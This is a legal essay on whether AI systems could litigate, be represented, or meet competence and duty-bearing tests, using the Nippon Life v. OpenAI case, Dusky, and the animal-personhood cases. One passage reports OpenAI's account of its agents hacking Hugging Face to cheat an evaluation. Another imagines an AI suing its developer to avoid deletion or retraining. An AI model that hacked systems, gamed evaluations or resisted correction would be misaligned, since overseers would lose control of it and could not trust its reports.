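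Brunell would have needed a lawyer on either theory. In *Amanda McClary v. UVM Medical Center, et al*, a Vermont Superior Court case, a mother brought malpractice claims largely on behalf of her child. The judge noted that, under a Vermont Supreme Court ruling, "a nonattorney guardian may not represent a ward". So even if Brunell had been officially appointed guardian of Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, he could not have argued their case himself.

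Richardson based the denial on the general rule that nobody may raise another person's legal rights, which he treated as part of standing. Harman-Heath describes next friends as a longstanding exception to that rule. The order does not discuss the exception, so it is weak authority against a future applicant who hires a lawyer, asks to be a next friend and offers evidence on each of the *Whitmore* conditions. Such an applicant would still have to show that the entities existed and had rights.

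No later order appears to have been published, so it is unclear whether the hearing that Richardson offered ever took place.

### Able to argue but not allowed to

The bookkeeping agent with the unpaid fee has the opposite problem. It could write a competent brief but might not be allowed to file it. A federal statute lets parties conduct their cases "personally or by counsel". In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), the Supreme Court observed that for most of two centuries corporations had been allowed to appear in federal court only through licensed lawyers, and that lower courts almost always applied the same rule to partnerships and associations.

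In *Rowland*, an association of prisoners wanted to sue without paying court fees because it had no funds. Five of the nine justices held that the statute on fee waivers covers only human beings. Justice Souter reasoned that an organisation may be short of money but cannot lack the necessities of life, so it cannot be poor in the sense the statute requires. If courts treated an AI agent like a company, an agent without money would have to hire a lawyer and also pay the filing fee, which *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) puts at $405 for a federal case. A human with no money could ask the court to waive the fee and then argue the case without a lawyer.

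The analogy with companies may not hold. A company can speak only through a human, so whoever appears for it is representing somebody else, but an agent that was a legal person could speak for itself. A judge might still insist on a lawyer because, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit noted in Mary Bush's case, the ban on lay representatives also protects the courts' authority over those who practise before them. Courts can fine or suspend lawyers, but it is unclear what would deter an agent with no assets or licence.

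Licensing rules have always depended on more than skill. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts that Indiana's constitution of 1851 let every voter practise law. Illinois was stricter, and in *Robb v. Smith* (1841) its supreme court rejected a brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it for the plaintiff. The court said that such limits protected the client from the mistakes and ignorance of "pretenders". The judges checked for a licence rather than the ability it is supposed to indicate, so an unlicensed AI agent would fail their test even if it wrote better briefs than most lawyers.

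*GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) describes an early attempt to use an artificial advocate, in a New York appeal court in March 2025. A man who was representing himself submitted a video of his oral argument, in which a realistic computer-generated figure began to address the judges. They stopped the video at once and rebuked him for not telling them beforehand that he would use an AI "representative". The judges objected to the lack of disclosure, and the man had a right to address them himself, so they did not need to decide whether an AI system could ever speak for someone else. The incident is nonetheless often presented as a court refusing to hear an AI lawyer.

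### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

On the day Brunell filed his motions, the insurer Nippon Life brought a case in Chicago that could produce a clearer answer. Graciela Dela Torre had claimed long-term disability benefits from Nippon and settled in January 2024, on terms that prevented her from reopening the dispute. When she had second thoughts a year later, her lawyer told her it was too late. According to Nippon's complaint, she uploaded his messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and tried to reopen the case herself.

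According to the complaint, reported in the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, ChatGPT helped with 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements. When the judge refused to reopen the case, Dela Torre used ChatGPT to start a new one. Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* puts the amount at stake at $10.3 million and argues that the underlying fault was in ChatGPT's design, which had no built-in line between giving legal information and practising law.

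OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the lawsuit. In a filing quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company wrote that "ChatGPT is not a person" and that it has no legal knowledge or skill. The company added that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool to do so, and that the judge in her cases should decide whether her arguments had merit.

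OpenAI's description of ChatGPT makes one argument about status and another about ability. The second is wrong if it refers to performance. According to PYMNTS, Nippon points out that ChatGPT can pass a bar exam, and Shah and Levy cite research in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored above every American jurisdiction's pass mark in a simulated exam. OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT was a helpful research aid that improved access to justice. Kalish accuses the company of wanting the benefits of two incompatible positions.

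The argument about status is stronger, but it may not protect OpenAI. If only a person can practise law, ChatGPT cannot break the licensing statute, however skilled it is. But OpenAI, the defendant, is a legal person. If a court regards ChatGPT as a tool, it must still decide who was using it to do legal work. Dela Torre would have been acting for herself, which the law allows, whereas OpenAI would have been a company giving legal help to a customer. Illinois has had a statute against that since 1917, but Kalish notes that Nippon did not rely on it. Nippon chose the older Attorney Act, which legislators wrote with unlicensed individuals in mind.

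The claims about interference and abuse of process also raise questions about knowledge and intent. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT predicts text and can have neither. Nippon cites legal scholars who found that AI agents persist, adapt and strategise in ways that the law usually treats as signs of intent. OpenAI answers that intent would require the AI to have "desired" the outcome. Nippon then quotes OpenAI's own account of an incident in which its agents hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI called the agents "hyperfocused" in that account and described them as acting deliberately to cheat an evaluation.

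This argument about the system's mind is awkward for the procedural claim, though it comes from the law of wrongful interference, not the rules on who may appear in court. The judge could also avoid it by accepting Nippon's alternative argument, that OpenAI itself showed the necessary intent in how it trained the model and knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. The case was still pending in October 2026, with no ruling on whether software can practise law.

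### What happens when litigants use AI

Dela Torre is one of a growing number of people who go to court without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33% of those filed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% of those filed afterwards. The share was still rising in the last quarter studied, when it reached 22.3%. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, using Shah and Levy's figures, reports 27,370 self-represented suits in 2023 and 41,490 in 2025.

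Cohen-Sasson estimated how many self-represented plaintiffs had drafted their complaints with AI by scoring 12,842 complaints, mostly civil rights and other statutory claims, on three features of AI prose: even sentence lengths, certain favourite words and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly. After subtracting that baseline, Cohen-Sasson found that 13.9% of the later complaints that did not use a standard court form looked AI-drafted. Because the method detects a style, it misses heavily edited AI drafts and cannot prove that any particular plaintiff used AI.

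Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI-text detector on random samples of 200 federal complaints a year. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. The samples include complaints by lawyers, whose documents are more likely to be in the archive, so the 18% is not an estimate for self-represented people alone.

The complaints that looked AI-drafted cited more law, with a median of 6.01 citations per thousand words against 4.40 in the others, but they did not do better. Among cases that had ended, Cohen-Sasson found that courts had dismissed 61.1% of the AI-flagged group and 53.6% of the rest. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of judgments in the first group and 8.4% in the second, but there were too few judgments to make much of that difference. AI may not have caused the extra dismissals, because someone whose case is so weak that no lawyer will take it has more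 reason to turn to a chatbot.

Shah and Levy also compared the periods before and after the new tools arrived, rather than individual complaints, and found little change in results. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% in the earlier period and 63% in the later one. The courts' workload changed much more. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than the earlier average.

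AI systems therefore already put arguments before judges, through humans who have the right to make them and who bear the consequences. Pierga mentions a Missouri litigant whom an appeal court ordered to pay $10,000 after a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases. The ABA Journal's *Pro se litigant starts trial with help of artificial intelligence* follows Daniel Jensen, a cannabis distributor who used Claude and ChatGPT to bring a contract claim in Georgia. The judge found 13 inaccurate or misleading citations in Jensen's briefs and ordered both sides to disclose any further use of AI, but the case went to a jury. At trial Jensen had to ask how to show evidence to a witness, and he struggled to organise copies of his exhibits. Courts treat a person's mental competence to conduct a case alone separately from the right to appear.

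### Representing an AI system against its developer

If an AI system acquires a right against its owner, such as a right not to be deleted, the owner can no longer go to court on its behalf, because the owner would be the defendant and could not also direct the claim. Courts have dealt with similar conflicts. The Privy Council wanted a disinterested next friend for the Mullick family's idol, and Rule 17(c) allows a judge to bypass a guardian whose interests conflict with the ward's.

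Finding a replacement representative can be difficult even for humans. In *Sam M. v. Carcieri*, Rhode Island's Child Advocate wanted to challenge the state's child welfare system on behalf of children in its care. She said the people closest to the children either had possible conflicts of interest or did not want to be involved, so she looked for outsiders. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit let the outsiders proceed as next friends. Otherwise, the children's isolation would have protected the state from their claims.

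A devoted user could show a closer relationship with an AI system than most outsiders could, but might mainly want the product to stay as it is. Brunell's claim to a lost income illustrates this conflict. Millions of people may use the same model, and two of them could demand opposite things in its name. A campaign group would have less personal interest in the product, but might care more about setting a precedent than about this particular client, a worry also raised about PETA's role in the case of the monkey Naruto. A court-appointed lawyer would avoid these problems, but someone would have to pay them, and the developer would hold most of the relevant evidence.

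An office like Te Pou Tupua looks like the most promising option. A legislature could give it a budget, technical staff and a right to inspect systems, and could prevent developers from choosing its members. Judges would also not have to decide which of several strangers was truly acting for the system. But legislators would first have to grant AI systems some rights, and exclusion laws do the opposite by declaring that AI systems cannot be legal persons.

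Even a well-funded representative would have trouble taking instructions from an AI system. In Simmons's case the courts accepted a competent man's decision to give up his appeal. But if an AI system suing its developer says it does not mind being deleted, and the developer trained it to say so, the waiver in effect comes from the defendant. The developer may also be able to read every message between the system and its lawyer. A judge could order the developer to save a copy of the system as it was before the dispute, provide a private channel, and stop retraining until the case was over, because retraining could change the system's instructions to its lawyer during the trial.

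## Understanding the proceedings

A client must be able to follow a case to instruct a lawyer. American courts have defined that ability most carefully for criminal defendants, because the Constitution forbids courts to try anyone who lacks it. Prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent with a crime while it is not a legal person, but writers on AI have used the criminal test to ask whether an agent could take part in a lawsuit.

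The test comes from the case of Milton Dusky, whom prosecutors accused of taking a girl across state lines and raping her. Psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia and reported that he could not properly help his lawyer, partly because he believed someone was framing him. The trial judge found him competent anyway, because he knew the time and place and could remember some events. In *Dusky v. United States* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough. A defendant must be able to consult his lawyer "with a reasonable degree of rational understanding" and have "a rational as ...". The justices ordered a new hearing on whether Dusky was currently competent and, if he was, a new trial.

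The word "rational" matters because a defendant with Dusky's suspicions may know what the charge is and what a judge does, and still be unable to use the advice of a lawyer he thinks is part of the plot. Yet most American competence standards do not mention rationality, as Felthous points out in *Competence to Stand Trial Should Require Rational Understanding*. Most statutes also require some mental abnormality, which *Dusky* does not, according to the *AAPL Practice Resource for the Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation of Competence* (2018), a guide by American forensic psychiatrists. The federal statute, for example, covers defendants with a "mental disease or defect". An AI agent has no disease, and it is unclear whether bad training would count as a defect. A judge who read the statute literally might have no power to declare even a severely confused agent incompetent.

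### Harder tasks, higher standards

A defendant can represent himself without being good at law. In *Faretta v. California* (1975), six US Supreme Court justices held that California had wrongly forced a public defender on a man who had clearly refused one. The trial judge had quizzed Faretta about hearsay and jury selection, but the majority considered his technical legal knowledge irrelevant. He had to understand the risks of defending himself and make his choice "with eyes open".

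Richard Moran shot and killed three people in Nevada in 1984 and then tried to kill himself. He asked to dismiss his lawyers and plead guilty so that nobody would present mitigating evidence at his sentencing. The court agreed and sentenced him to death. A federal appeals court later ruled that waiving counsel and pleading guilty require more ability than standing trial does, including a capacity for "reasoned choice". In *Godinez v. Moran* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and applied the *Dusky* standard to all of these decisions. It added that the trial judge must separately make sure that the defendant's choice is knowing and voluntary. The Court explained in a footnote that competence is the ability to understand the proceedings, while a knowing choice requires the defendant to actually understand what he is giving up.

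Severe mental illness can leave a defendant able to work with a lawyer but unable to conduct a trial alone, which requires organising a defence, arguing points of law and questioning witnesses. Ahmad Edwards, who had schizophrenia, tried to steal a pair of shoes from an Indiana department store in 1999, fired at a security officer and wounded a bystander. After two stays in a state hospital he was fit to stand trial with a lawyer, but the judge would not let him defend himself. In *Indiana v. Edwards* (2008), seven justices of the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows such a refusal.

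Justice Scalia dissented. He thought a defendant who understands the risks has a right to make his own case, even badly. Edwards had wanted to plead self-defence, but his lawyer argued instead that he had not meant to kill anyone, and the jury convicted him. Scalia also pointed out that Edwards, when questioned by the judge, had correctly explained how jury selection works.

These decisions take for granted that a person who can run a trial can also follow one. AI models may not fit that pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) compared humans with 18 models on questions meant to be easy for people. Across 19 kinds of question, the ones humans found harder tended to be easier for models (rank correlation −0.64). Humans did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects in pictures. The selection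 of questions may exaggerate the contrast, because at least one model had failed each of them. Still, an agent that drafts an excellent motion could miscount the photographs attached to it, so a judge could not safely infer the simpler ability from the harder one.

### How clinicians test a defendant

Judges usually ask a psychiatrist or psychologist to assess a defendant whose competence is in doubt. One common tool is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for criminal cases, a structured interview of 22 questions. The publisher's description, PAR's *MacCAT-CA*, lists its length as 25 to 55 minutes. Sixteen questions concern a short story about an invented crime, so that defendants can discuss the law without discussing what they did. Eight of these test understanding of the legal system, and eight test reasoning, such as weighing a plea. The last six concern the defendant's own case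 and measure appreciation, which Palo Alto University describes as the ability to apply legal knowledge to oneself, with beliefs based on reality rather than delusions. A defendant who can define a plea bargain but is certain that God will end his trial before the verdict would do well on understanding and badly on appreciation.

The examiner compares the answers with those of 729 real defendants and rates the impairment on each scale as minimal, mild or clinically significant. *Dusky* requires "sufficient" ability but doesn't define how much that is, so no score settles whether a defendant is competent, and the judge decides. *Evaluating Competency to Stand Trial with Evidence-Based Practice* recommends that clinicians combine the results of such interviews with other evidence.

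No published study appears to have given a language model this interview or any other test of fitness to stand trial. Current models would probably find the questions about the invented crime easy. Their answers on appreciation would be difficult to score, because an examiner has to compare a defendant's beliefs with the defendant's actual situation, and the facts of an AI system's situation are disputed. Nobody knows whether a conviction would matter to the system, or whether the system or its owner would bear the punishment.

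ScienceAlert's *Scientists Tested AI for Cognitive Decline. The Results Were a Shock* reports that researchers gave older chatbots a test for human cognitive decline. Among those tested, newer versions scored higher, and the researchers accepted that no score could diagnose a chatbot with dementia. A MacArthur score would have the same limitation because its norms describe human defendants.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) comes closer to testing appreciation, although it concerns other people's lives rather than the model's own. It rated 15 models on 400 scenarios, and all of them described a person's situation better than they reasoned about what that situation allowed the person to do, with reasoning scores 24% lower on average. The gap was only 5% for the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so the weakness seems to largely disappear in better models.

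### Witnesses and contracts

Courts traditionally expected a witness to have perceived the events, to remember and describe them, and to understand the duty to tell the truth. The standard was not high. At the trial for his father's murder, a five-year-old boy told the judge that the bad man would get him if he lied, and the Supreme Court approved his testimony in *Wheeler v. United States* (1895).

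Federal courts have since relaxed even these requirements. Under Rule 601 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, every person is competent to testify unless another rule provides otherwise, and the jury decides how much of the testimony to believe. A witness still needs personal knowledge of the facts and must swear or affirm to tell the truth. An AI agent does not qualify, however good its memory, because it is not a person. Its logs can still be evidence, usually with a human to explain how the system produced them.

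Many American courts follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law. Under it, people can cancel a contract if a mental illness or defect left them unable to reasonably understand the deal and its consequences. They can also cancel if they understood the deal but could not act reasonably about it, provided the other side had reason to know of their condition.

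*TriBench-Ko* (2026), which tests how well AI models handle court work, uses a South Korean Supreme Court case about a mortgage. The court held that the contract was void because the plaintiff had lacked the capacity to make such a decision, so nobody had to cancel it. The plaintiff had appeared in person and signed, but the court found that neither act proved that the plaintiff understood the legal consequences. The lawsuit was still procedurally valid.

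A person who fails a competence test therefore loses less than the word "incompetent" suggests. The court postponed Edwards's trial until his doctors reported that he had improved. A person who cannot testify may still be a party, and one who has cancelled a contract may still own property and sue. They all remain legal persons, because adult humans have never had to pass a competence test to become legal persons. The protection depends on that status, since only someone who can be prosecuted needs a trial postponed.

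Competence is also awkward for the procedural claim, because a threshold that tests mental abilities can hardly show that procedure matters more than intelligence.

### Alexander's case against chatbots

The legal scholar Heather Alexander applies these tests to AI in the 2026 essay *Mens ReAI?*. Courts normally infer a mind from what people say and write, but Alexander argues that competence is one of the few areas of law in which judges look more closely at what lies behind the words, so fluency alone might not qualify a machine. In this account, a logical system follows rules, while a rational one also decides which rules to follow and keeps its beliefs and decisions coherent.

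Chatbots might fail *Dusky* on this reading because they hallucinate, stating falsehoods as facts, and because they lack a unified identity. One model can adopt many personas, each running copy is separate, and a persona can drift during a single conversation. Alexander also doubts that they would make reliable witnesses, and recalls a chatbot that insisted in late 2025 that the playwright Tom Stoppard was alive, although he had died the week before. Alexander suggests that a chatbot might be able to repeat notes it had taken, but perhaps not serve as an expert witness.

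The Stoppard mistake does not show irrationality by itself. A model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so it can lack information about later events and get them wrong. The model's insistence on the mistake is more worrying, because a good witness admits when they don't know something.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures this tendency. The testing firm asks models factual questions and looks at the ones they do not answer correctly. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of these that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The lowest rate was 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, as Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

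Greater accuracy does not make a model more candid. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly, more than half of the questions it did not get right. A year earlier, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones on the original version of the test, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Alexander's generalisation was fair then, but models now differ too much for a judge to rule on chatbots as a class.

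Hallucination also may not matter much under *Dusky*, which concerns a defendant's understanding of the proceedings. A man who believes the moon landings were faked can be fit for trial. A lawyer would find it harder to defend an agent that invented facts about its own case. Even so, when people without lawyers file citations that a chatbot invented, judges treat them as careless rather than incompetent.

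A client's instructions should also not change with the phrasing of the lawyer's question. Kelly and colleagues tested for this by writing four versions of each question and asking each model every version six times. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts, and they estimated from its results a 92.4% chance that it would get all four versions right four times each. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 91.2% and 63.0%, and for the weakest model 68.7% and 18.6%. Misread images accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, which would matter more for an eyewitness than for a client discussing a settlement. On questions without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure.

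People made mistakes too. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and three out of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened (a question the researchers later dropped). Kelly and colleagues did not test whether the same person would answer consistently, so how people would have done on the stricter measure is unknown. *Dusky* requires only a reasonable degree of rational understanding, and several of these models would probably meet a standard that tolerates ordinary human error.

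Alexander's point about identity is stronger, at least against a bare chatbot. But *Artificial Persons* (2026), a philosophical work, mainly considers a language model combined with software that gives it memory, planning and tools. If that whole system were the client, its records and goals would persist after any one conversation. Drift in its behaviour would resemble a fluctuating illness, which courts already know how to handle. In *Drope v. Missouri* (1975), the Supreme Court told trial judges to watch for changes in a defendant's competence throughout a trial, and Edwards had three competency hearings in under three years. Deciding which copy of a model is the party is a problem of identification, which would arise even if the system were perfectly rational.

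### What a right answer shows

Even an agent that answered every question about its trial correctly might not understand the trial. Judges treat a few sensible answers from a human as evidence of broader understanding, since a person who can explain a plea bargain in their own words usually understands much else about the case. The same answer from a model is weaker evidence, because the model was probably trained on thousands of explanations of plea bargains, and perhaps on the manuals for competence interviews. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or had accepted a false premise.

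*LexGenius* (2025) tested 12 models on Chinese legal questions and found that they reproduced the structure of legal texts well but struggled with ambiguity and conflicts between values. It concluded that the models copy the form of law "without truly understanding it". This conclusion goes beyond the results, because lower scores on harder questions show a weaker ability rather than no ability. The models tested are also more than a year old.

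*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) offers a more useful standard, under which someone who has mastered a concept changes their answer when relevant details change but not when irrelevant ones do. In five experiments, the answers of 13 models reflected both the text of a rule and its purpose, even when the researchers reworded the cases and instructions.

A court's expert could use this method by describing an imaginary tribunal where silence counts as a confession, asking the agent what a defendant there should do, and changing the rules until memorised answers would not help. An agent that kept answering well would have shown the practical ability that *Dusky* requires. It would not have shown that it has an inner experience of understanding, but courts do not ask human defendants to prove that either. This supports the procedural claim as it applies to sentience,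 but not as it applies to intelligence.

Poor answers can also mislead. The competence rule may have begun with defendants in early English courts who did not plead. A jury had to decide whether they were "obstinately mute" or mute "by visitation of God", and officials piled weights on the chests of the obstinate until they answered or died. Clinicians still have to distinguish defendants who cannot cooperate from those who will not. When Alexander asked Claude whether it might hire a lawyer, it replied that it could not maintain a relationship with one "in any meaningful sense", but that answer may reflect its training more than its abilities.

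### Memory between sessions

Many AI systems start each session with no memory of the last. Stephen Martin, who has proposed a test of AI personhood based partly on the ability to understand duties, argues that this could disqualify them. A system that may lose its "sense of self" between learning of a duty and having to perform it arguably cannot understand and keep to that duty. Martin compares such a system to an elderly person who sold a house in a lucid moment and later could not remember doing so, and cites *Krasner v. Berk*, a 1974 Massachusetts decision.

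Those facts seem to come from a later Massachusetts case, *Farnum v. Silvano* (1989), in which a 90-year-old woman with a brain disease sold her house for little more than half its value to a young man who mowed her lawn. *Krasner* concerned a doctor with dementia who had signed an agreement to share the rent of an office. Neither case makes later forgetting a reason to cancel a contract. The *Farnum* court required more than "a transient surge of lucidity" because a seller must understand, at the time of the sale, what it will mean for her. Someone who signs a lease with full understanding and loses their memory in a car crash a month later still owes the rent. If an AI agent were a legal person, a contract that it understood when it agreed to it could still bind it after it had forgotten the agreement.

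Criminal courts take a similar approach to amnesia. In *Wilson v. United States* (1968), the defendant had fractured his skull in a car chase and remembered nothing of the robberies he was accused of. The federal appeals court in Washington did not treat his amnesia as an automatic bar to a trial, but sent the case back for the trial judge to consider how far it had affected his ability to help his lawyer and testify, and whether other evidence could fill the gap. An AI system without any memory between sessions is more like a defendant who forgets each day's hearing by the next morning. Such a defendant would be in a much worse position than Wilson, since he could never discuss the trial as a whole.

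Technical changes are making this comparison less apt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a feature of its coding tool, experimental at launch, that lets the model keep notes when it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. The model can also search earlier windows for details the notes left out. Similarly, if human witnesses can no longer remember an event well enough to testify fully, a federal court may let them read out a record they made or approved while it was fresh in their minds. But a human usually knows who has had access to their diary, whereas an agent might have no way of telling whether its operator had edited its notes.

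### The objection from disability rights

Many disability lawyers reject tests of mental ability for legal capacity. Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity here includes both holding rights and being able to act on them.

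The committee that monitors the convention set out the strictest reading in its General Comment No. 1 (2014). It separated legal capacity from mental capacity, meaning a person's decision-making skills, and argued that a lack of skill never justifies removing legal capacity. It objected that states apply functional tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that such tests presume an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of another person's mind. The committee said states should instead help people make their own decisions, for example through plain explanations or the support of someone they trust. If nobody can find out what a person wants after a serious effort, others should follow the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences, not their own idea of the person's best interests.

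Marlon Noble's case shows how a rule can harm the person it is supposed to protect. Noble, an Aboriginal Australian man with an intellectual disability, was charged with sexual offences. In 2003 a court found him unfit to plead, and he spent more than ten years in prison without a conviction. The UN committee decided in 2016 that Australia had violated his rights, including those under Article 12, because he never received the support he needed to answer the charges.

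Critics reply that abolishing the tests would endanger the people it is meant to protect. *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights* (Freeman et al., 2015) argues that the General Comment threatens disabled people's access to health care and justice, and even their right to life. A defendant who cannot follow a trial even with the best available support might be convicted because he never mentioned an alibi. When a person is in a coma, a "best interpretation" of their wishes is still somebody else's decision. Canada and Australia formally declared that, in their understanding, Article 12 permits substitute decision-making. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, so American judges continue to apply *Dusky*.

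The critics seem right that some people need another person to decide for them. But the committee's distinction between status and skill still holds, because a guardian can make decisions for someone who remains a legal person with equal rights.

Article 12 protects humans, so it doesn't directly protect AI systems, but it does undermine one argument for excluding them. If poor understanding is no reason to deny a human legal capacity, then it doesn't explain why an AI system should lack it. A government could answer that the convention is about equality among humans and leaves governments free to test machines however they like. That answer is consistent, but it makes being human the real requirement, which a machine would not meet even if it passed every test of competence.

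Alexander partly agrees with the disability lawyers. Courts test particular humans to protect them and give them a fair trial, and Alexander doubts that courts should use such a test merely to stop an AI system from being heard. If a state declared that AI systems were not persons, none of them could challenge the declaration in court, which Alexander calls a catch-22. Supporters of an AI agent could also use the committee's emphasis on support to ask a court to assess the agent with access to its notes and search tools.

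## Bearing duties as a condition of having rights

Since 2013, a campaign group called the Nonhuman Rights Project has asked courts in several American states to free chimpanzees and elephants. It argues that the animals' mental abilities should entitle them to habeas corpus, a procedure that makes whoever is holding a prisoner justify the detention to a judge. No American court has ordered a release. One reason judges have given is that a being that cannot bear legal duties should not have legal rights. Unlike an elephant, an AI agent might be able to bear such duties.

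### Tommy and Happy

Tommy was a chimpanzee in Gloversville, New York, whose owners allegedly kept him caged in a warehouse. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked the court to widen the common-law meaning of "person", and submitted statements from scientists that chimpanzees are self-aware and autonomous. It did not accuse the owners of breaking any animal welfare law. In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, Justice Peters (2014), writing for a unanimous panel of five appeal judges, refused to widen the definition.

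Peters noted that habeas corpus had never freed an animal, but she did not treat this as decisive, because courts have often extended the procedure to new situations. Her main reason for denying chimpanzees a right to liberty came from social contract theory, in which society gives people rights in return for accepting responsibilities. Chimpanzees cannot accept responsibilities, and she wrote that "it is this incapability" that made it inappropriate to give them the right. On her account, companies can be persons because they bear duties.

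In *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*, Steven Wise, who had argued Tommy's case, called this ground for the decision unprecedented. Kurki reports that the group also complained that many of the scholars Peters cited define a person as a holder of rights *or* duties. On that definition, a single right would make Tommy a person even if he could not bear duties.

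The group tried again for Tommy and a second chimpanzee, Kiko, in a different appeal court. In the New York Appellate Division's *In re Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery* (2017), five judges rejected the petitions as repeats of earlier ones and explained why they would have failed anyway. One reason was that the group had not suggested that a chimpanzee accused of a crime could be fit to stand trial. When the Harvard professor Laurence Tribe pointed out that medieval courts tried animals for attacking people and eating crops, the judges replied that none of those trials took place in modern times or in New York.

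In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny* (2022), New York's highest court ruled five to two against Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years (Dhanis and Nerozzi, 2022). Writing for the majority, Chief Judge DiFiore accepted that elephants are intelligent and that animals can feel, but held that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans".

The duties argument plays a smaller part in DiFiore's opinion than in Peters's. She wrote only that personhood is "often connected" with the capacity to take on duties, which animals lack both individually and as a group. She gave more space to the consequences of letting Happy, an elephant, challenge her captivity. People might then bring cases for farm animals, pets and laboratory animals too, and judges would have no clear standard for deciding which species qualified. DiFiore also pointed out that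 the campaigners wanted to move Happy to a sanctuary, and took this as an admission that Happy had no right to be free.

Judge Wilson, dissenting, thought the majority had confused the ability to confer rights with the ability to hold them. Humans often give rights to animals, even though elephants cannot give rights to humans. For example, a federal law forbids people to capture or kill bald eagles, which in Wilson's view gives eagles a right without imposing any duty on them. He also doubted that humans fulfil their own duties, citing an estimate that 70% of Americans have committed an offence punishable by jail.

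Judge Rivera's dissent relied on the history of habeas corpus. In 1860 New York's highest court upheld the release of enslaved people whom the law of other states treated as property. In 1879 a federal court heard a petition from Standing Bear, a Native American leader, although the government argued that he was not a "person" under the law. Rivera concluded that habeas corpus had never required a captive to have full rights and duties.

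This history shows that a captive can go to court without already having recognised rights. It is weaker evidence against the argument that rights require the capacity to bear duties, because these captives had that capacity. Standing Bear could understand and keep a promise, and courts punished enslaved people for crimes. To refute the argument, the dissenters needed an example of a captive who could bear no duties.

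### Babies and people in comas

In 2018 New York's highest court declined to hear the second case about the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*, Judge Fahey (2018) agreed with that outcome on procedural grounds but criticized the lower courts for denying chimpanzees rights because they cannot bear duties. Infants and comatose adults cannot bear duties either, he wrote, yet nobody objects when a parent uses habeas corpus to recover a baby. Fahey borrowed the philosopher Tom Regan's distinction between moral agents, who can choose to act as morality requires, and moral patients, who can be wronged. A baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent, and Fahey thought the same might be true of a chimpanzee.

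The courts had anticipated this objection. Peters conceded in a footnote that some humans are less able to bear duties than others, but said that "collectively, human beings possess the unique ability to bear legal responsibility". The judges in the 2017 case answered that infants and comatose people are "still human beings, members of the human community".

Fahey replied that this makes duties irrelevant, because the chimpanzees lose simply for not being human. Wilson added that social contract theory does not support the argument either. A contract binds those who agree to it, and the theory does not let some members of a species agree on behalf of the rest. A child born with severe brain damage may never be able to bear a duty, and other people's ability to do so does not give the child that ability, just as other people's good eyesight does not qualify a blind man for a driving licence.

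A serious defence of the species rule is that it protects humans who would fail a test of intelligence, and DiFiore observed that nobody could apply such a test to humans. This is a reason to guarantee rights to all humans, but it gives no reason to refuse them to other beings. A legal system could let humans qualify by birth and other beings by ability. The infant objection therefore defeats the claim that a being must be able to bear duties before it can have rights, although it does not show that animals should have any particular right.

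### Elephants after *Breheny*

Later courts have relied on the wording of statutes. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 6–0 against five elderly African elephants, with the seventh justice not taking part. Colorado's habeas corpus statute applies to "any person", and the justices reasoned that legislators would have said so plainly if they had meant to include animals. The Ninth Circuit had used the same reasoning against the whales and the macaque Naruto.

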